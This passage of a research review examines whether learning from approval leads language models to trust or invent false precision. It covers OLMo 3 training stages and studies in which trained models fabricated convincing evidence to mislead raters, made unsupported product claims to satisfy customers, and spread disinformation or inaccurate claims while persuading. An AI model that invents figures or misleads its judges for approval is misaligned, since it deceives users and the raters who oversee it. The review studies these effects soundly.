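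Pradhan and Goley also tested whether the analyst's wording caused the change in the estimate. They added random noise to the model's representation of that wording, then restored the representation one layer at a time and measured how much of the original estimate returned. The wording mattered most when the analyst stood alone. Qwen processed valid and impossible statistics in nearly the same way at every layer. The method tracked only the first digit of the estimate and skipped the written reasoning, so it could miss a discount that was small or that the model made while reasoning.

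### The OLMo 3 training stages

OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from successive stages of training, so Pradhan and Goley could test at which stage the weakness arises. They compared four versions. The first had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. The second had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The last two had also gone through reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks with checkable answers.

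The table shows the difference in the reliance index for three comparisons, with 95% intervals for the last.

| Training stage | Sound method and valid statistics, against bare claim | Sound method, against unsuitable method | Valid statistics, against impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05) |
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05) |
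| Reinforcement learning, OLMo 3.0 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.07) |
| Reinforcement learning, OLMo 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.06 (0.04 to 0.09) |

After supervised fine-tuning, the difference between valid and impossible statistics was too small to distinguish from zero. It reached 0.06 by the end of training, equivalent to less than two percentage points of retention on the venture-capital scale. OLMo 3.1 extended OLMo 3.0's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, but this made almost no difference to how well the model separated valid statistics from impossible ones.

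Pradhan and Goley conclude that these training stages reinforce models' tendency to trust analytical language without teaching them to verify numbers. The conclusion about verification fits the results well. The conclusion about trust is less certain, because DPO reduced the influence of a well-described claim from 0.61 to 0.50, and only the later reinforcement learning raised it again. Pradhan and Goley also say that models' ability to tell sound from unsuitable methods improved steadily, but it fell from 0.44 to 0.39 during DPO.

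If learning from people's approval caused the effect, it should appear when a model trains on human ratings. None of the OLMo stages provides that test. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olmo 3* that the example reasoning for supervised fine-tuning came largely from two other language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For DPO, they paired answers from a large Qwen model with answers from a much smaller one and treated the large model's answers as better. During reinforcement learning, programs checked mathematics, code and instruction-following, while a Qwen model judged general chat, which made up about a fifth of the prompts.

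Human preferences could still have influenced OLMo indirectly, because it learned from the answers of models that had their own earlier training. But the series can't separate that influence from everything else in those answers.

The experiment also didn't include a pretrained base model, which has only learned to predict text. The earliest version tested already had the weakness, so it could have come from supervised fine-tuning or from the pretraining text. Pradhan and Goley suggest an explanation based on the pretraining text. Published analyses tend to be more reliable than bare claims, and their statistics are nearly always consistent, so a model trained on them can learn to associate technical language with quality but sees few examples of impossible intervals.

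Researchers could run the missing comparison, because Ettinger and colleagues released the base models and intermediate versions. A version from the end of the first training stage would be a better starting point than the final base model, whose later training already included instructions and examples of written reasoning. The earlier version might not follow the chat instructions, but researchers could write the start of its reply so that a number comes next, as Pradhan and Goley did when they traced the wording's influence.

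### Weighing sources and grading answers

The experiment's relevance to feedback training depends on whether a model that accepts an impossible interval in a work chat would also reward an answer that contains one. A model judge may be told to look for errors, and that instruction helped models find the interval in isolated messages. Reward models may score an answer without writing out any reasoning, and their biases vary widely.

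Even in the work chat, it is unclear how much a model should discount the analyst's estimate. The fictional company has no true retention rate, so adopting 75 percent is not an error in itself. A careful reader might suspect a typo in the interval and still trust an estimate from 2,400 accounts over an executive's guess. Another might decide that the analyst is incompetent or dishonest and ignore the figure. The experiment therefore shows whether models respond to the flaw, but not whether they respond by the right amount.

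The instructions also required a single number and gave no option to decline or to ask the analyst for an explanation. An assistant that could reply "the interval looks wrong, please check it" might handle the problem better.

Anyone repeating the experiment would need the exact threads behind the results, because some of the printed examples are inconsistent. In the sample venture-capital thread, the partner estimates 85 percent, although the thread's description says the partner disagrees with the analyst. One reply presented as a marketing example discusses an estimate of 3.8 percent, which matches none of the marketing messages. These inconsistencies may be left over from an earlier version.

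Pradhan and Goley compare the models' behaviour to fast, automatic thinking in people, and acknowledge that this is an interpretation. No people did the same task, so the experiment can't show that people would treat the statistics more sensibly. The students who took extra digits as a sign of confidence, and the readers who were impressed by a meaningless equation, suggest that many people would not. A fair comparison would give the same threads to investors, marketers and epidemiologists under similar time pressure.

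Two related studies tested how models weigh sources, without using impossible statistics. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with a hint from a predictor, and stated how often the predictor was right. If a predictor is right with probability $r$ and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong options, its hint should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by

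$$\frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

At 25 percent, the factor is 1 and the hint should have no effect. At 0 percent, the hint should rule out the suggested answer. Both models still moved substantially towards the suggested answer in both cases, and they moved further at 1 percent than at 5 percent. This fits Pradhan and Goley's finding that models can read a number about reliability without using it properly. The calculation here is unambiguous, unlike the one for the marketing p-value.

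In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models on conflicting information and found that the models preferred institutions, such as governments and newspapers, to individuals and social media. In the work chat, however, a description of a sound method often gave a single analyst more influence than the bank. Perhaps models prefer institutions by default, but technical detail can outweigh that preference.

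A test closer to feedback training would have model judges grade reports that give a wrong retention rate, where a record shows the right one. Some reports would give only the rate, and others would add either the valid interval or the impossible one. If judges scored reports with the impossible interval higher than reports with no interval, they would be rewarding false precision that they could have detected from the sample size in the same sentence.

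## Training experiments: what learning from approval does to claims and numbers

None of the OLMo 3 stages used human ratings, so they could not show how learning from people's approval affects a model's claims. Several other experiments compare models before and after such training, or nearly do, but they measure different things.

Training may change how a chatbot describes the town of 31,000 people. The answer may contain more claims, for example about schools and a railway station. It may state the same claim more exactly, with "48,317 residents" instead of "about 50,000". Or it may contain a larger number of false exact figures. Longer answers alone can cause this last change. If a model gives ten exact figures per answer instead of five, and the same share are wrong, it gives twice as many wrong figures without stating any claim more exactly.

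### Raters accept more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether feedback training makes wrong answers harder to catch. In a reading task, a small language model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, another small model wrote a Python program to solve a problem.

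For the reading task, the reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on visitors' votes on LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed its two easiest tests. This imitated the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

The researchers then had 35 raters judge the reading answers and 10 students judge the programs, which took about 150 hours in total. Raters did not know whether an answer came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgments. They had ten minutes to judge a program and three minutes to judge a reading answer, with the passage available. The average passage had about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read.

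| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Rater errors, before | Rater errors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The paper summarises these results as increases of 24 percent for reading and 18 percent for programming, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, raters accepted about 60 percent more wrong answers in both tasks. With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance. Approval of the models' answers rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

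Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding actual correctness. Those models' wrong answers misled raters much less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the effect.

### Was the invented evidence numerical?

Raters' comments help explain why they accepted more wrong answers. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but raters found the trained version's more convincing. The earlier version sometimes invented evidence that was irrelevant or made no sense. The trained version also contradicted itself less and was better at picking real quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer.

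One of the printed examples is a question about the economics of open-access journals, which are free to read. The earlier version argued in general terms, without figures. The trained version presented what looked like quotations from the passage, with gains of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy, $16 billion for the American one and $25.8 million, "or 0.03 percent", for Australia's. The rater accepted the wrong answer and commented that the "statement and statistics" showed it was correct.

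Wen and colleagues call these statistics fabricated, but they don't print the passage, so readers of the paper can't tell which figures the model invented and which it may have copied. But the Australian figures can't both be right, though a rater with three minutes is unlikely to work that out. If $25.8 million were 0.03 percent of the economy, the whole economy would have been worth $86 billion, less than a tenth of its actual size.

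In this example, a rater credited exact figures that supported a wrong answer, as the theory predicts. But this is only one example, and in another the earlier version seems to be the one that quotes a figure, an average publishing fee of about $1,300. Other examples use supposed quotations from stories, such as one about a character's disguise. The researchers did not count figures before and after training, so their study can't show whether training made figures more common.

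### What the training set-up left out

Three critics later examined the published code and found that it cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it judged between 86 and 89 percent of the shortened ones insufficient to answer the reading questions. During training, the reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

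The critics say that the paper never mentions this. An appendix table omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the language model's inputs, even though the language model saw part of it. So a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The critics suspect that the token limit encouraged dense programs that raters found hard to read, but they did not rerun the experiment.

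The critics reran the reading experiment with the general reward model but without human raters. Under the original conditions, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. Their trained models also nearly always gave the same letter, whatever the question. The critics then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward rose too.

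The critics attribute the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, entirely to the missing text, but one of their own runs contradicts this. When they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the pattern did not return. The newer model or the new instructions must have made some difference, and the critics did not test the two separately.

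The rerun had no human raters, so it also couldn't test whether training makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. A model that is right 72 percent of the time could still have learned to argue better for its wrong answers. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. They doubt only that this experiment shows how strongly it happens in ordinary training with paid raters.

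The original researchers reply that they built the flaws into the reward on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. They say they never instructed or trained the models to deceive, and that popular training software often shortens inputs. They accept that people may disagree about whether the resulting deception counts as unintended.

The missing passage is less of a defect for studying unverifiable numbers than for studying reading comprehension. A rater who judges "48,317 residents" without a census table is in much the same position as a reward model without the passage, and the model that wrote the figure may not have had the correct one either. The original experiment is relevant to that situation, while the corrected run is a better guide to questions where the model and its judge both have the text.

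### Claims that the customer cannot check

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant in a simulated shop. The assistant knew some features of each product, while the customer saw only the price. A customer might ask whether a phone supports 5G. The assistant's data showed that the product had the feature in a third of the 3,600 scenarios, showed that it lacked the feature in another third, and did not include the answer in the rest.

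They compared the open model Llama-3-8B before and after feedback training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. A model judge sorted its answers:

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after | Expressed uncertainty, before | Expressed uncertainty, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Not in the data | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
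| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

Training raised the share of definite answers, whether yes or no, from about 68 to 94 percent. The assistant's data supported 73 percent of its claims that a product had the feature before training, but only 39 percent afterwards.

Liang and colleagues conclude that training increases such claims most when the information is missing, which is true in percentage points but not in relative terms. The rate rose 64 points (fourfold) when information about a feature was missing, and 56 points (nearly sixfold) when the product lacked the feature.

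They also calculated how closely the model's claims followed its own beliefs. They asked it a multiple-choice question about each feature and took the probability of its first word as its belief. If $r$ is the correlation between these probabilities and what the model told customers, their index is

$$B=1-|r|,$$

so that 0 means claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 means they are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues read this as growing indifference to the truth. An assistant that has simply learned to answer "yes" to almost everything would also tend to score high, so the index can't separate a general indifference from one bad habit.

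Another model judge labeled four kinds of misleading language. In the shop, confident claims without evidence ("unverified claims") rose by 55.6 percent (apparently percentage points) after training. On a broader test with 100 kinds of AI assistant, they rose by 9.4 percent. The labels are subjective, and people agreed with one another only slightly about them (0.03 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement), although the judge's labels matched the majority view 70 to 90 percent of the time.

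Vague qualifiers, such as "may help in some cases", also became more common, by 26.8 percent in the shop and 9.9 percent on the broader test. Training for satisfaction produced both more unsupported assertions and more vagueness, which doesn't fit a simple shift towards exact statements. The shop couldn't have shown a shift towards more exact numbers anyway, because its features were either categories, such as "4K" and "8K", or yes-or-no, such as 5G, where a false "yes" is unsupported but adds no digits.

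### Writing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the choices of simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They wrote two versions of each text, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them in the role of 20 different people. One method trained the models to imitate the version most of the audience preferred. A second method also trained them to predict what the audience thought of each version.

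GPT-4o then checked texts about new products, candidates and articles for false or harmful content. The table shows the share it flagged for false content.

| Kind of text | Model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
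| Campaign statements | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

El and Zou report a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, or from about 17 to about 49 of the 1,024 posts in the test set. Llama's rate fell by almost 29 percent under the same method. El and Zou average the relative changes for both models and both methods and report an increase of 71 percent. Averaging the rates themselves gives a rise from 4.7 to 5.2 percent, an increase of about 11 percent. The two averages differ so much because Qwen's low starting rate makes its relative change large.

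The sales results also cast doubt on whether false claims won the audience over. Under the first method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by more than half, but the audience barely preferred its new pitches, choosing them 50.08 percent of the time. Llama's new pitches won 56.26 percent of the time under the same method, though its rate of misrepresentation hardly rose.

El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the earlier ones in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent). GPT-4o flagged misrepresentation in only 2.6 percent of the trained model's descriptions, so most of that preference must have come from something else.

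In one example, a model trained on audience approval wrote a social media post that inflated the number of deaths reported in the news article. But the disinformation rate covers false statements of every kind, so it doesn't show how often the models changed figures. An inflated death toll is also not necessarily more precise than the true one.

### More claims and lower accuracy

Experiments on political persuasion provide the most detailed counts of claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the opinions of 76,977 people in the UK. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version with web search rated each claim's accuracy. On a sample, these counts and ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

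To make models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This selection doesn't change the language model, but it favours high-reward answers much as the amplification formula describes for training. With open Llama models, the method raised persuasion by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and added 1.15 claims per conversation. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points.

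Training the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations didn't make them more persuasive, but it raised their share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points. Learning from persuasive examples therefore doesn't always lead to more false claims. Some of these conversations came from GPT-4o, which may have been more accurate than the models that copied it.

Instructions had larger effects than either method. When told to rely on facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62 percent were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78 percent were accurate. It therefore made roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation when told to rely on facts and evidence, compared with about two at most otherwise.

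OpenAI's own training also affected persuasiveness and accuracy. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI's methods are not public, so nobody outside the company can say whether learning from approval caused either change.

False claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to use invented information, its inaccurate claims increased by 2.5 points, but it did not become more persuasive. Across their experiments, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

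In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) instructed recent models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information, without training them for the task. In text conversations about political issues, AI changed people's opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, on the same kind of scale. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

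Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims for 75 percent. This is good evidence that the claims themselves caused these differences, but it is not conclusive, because the limit on AI changed the length and timing of its messages as well as the number of claims.

Listeners rarely noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' belief that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. If raters are equally poor at noticing errors, training a model on their scores will do little to reward accuracy. But raters can differ from these listeners, who were not trying to find mistakes.

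These counts do not measure how precise each claim is. "The town has 48,317 residents" and "the town has about 50,000 residents" each count as one claim, as does "the town lies on a river", so an answer could become much more precise without changing its score. Neither persuasion study reports numerical claims separately.

### Counting numbers separately

The table compares what the five studies measured. None of them measured changes in how precise the models' claims were or examined false numbers separately.

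| Study | What the models learned from, or what the test varied | Number of claims | False or unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Reward models, or two easy program tests | Not counted | Not counted, but raters accepted more wrong answers |
| Liang and colleagues | User satisfaction | More definite answers | More |
| El and Zou | Choices of simulated audiences | Not counted | More in most cases, including one altered death toll |
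| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Selection of replies by predicted persuasion | More | A larger share inaccurate |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Limits on length and speed, no training | More without the limits | Accuracy varied widely between models |

Leng and colleagues' before-and-after comparison did isolate one kind of number, stated confidence, but it showed higher scores, not more exact ones.

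Researchers could get a first estimate from the materials that Hackenburg and colleagues published from their 2025 study, by sorting the rated claims into those with a number and those without. If selecting for persuasiveness increased numerical claims faster than other claims, that would suggest that it favours numbers specifically. An equal rate of increase would suggest that numerical claims increased only as part of a general increase in claims.

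The social media task would suit a new training experiment because every post has a source article. A program could check each figure in posts written before and after training against the article and classify it as an exact copy, a correct rounding, an altered value or a figure with no source. Changing "dozens of deaths" to "47 deaths" would add precision, while changing 47 to 60 would only alter the value. Counting figures per 100 words as well as per post would help show whether training made the model favor numbers or just longer posts.

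Such an experiment would need two audiences, one that sees the article and one that doesn't. The theory predicts that invented figures increase more when the audience can't check them. The experiment would also need a control model trained on posts picked at random from the same pairs, because training a model on its own writing can change its style even without anyone's preferences. If the control model produced as many new figures as the others, the audience's approval would not be the cause.
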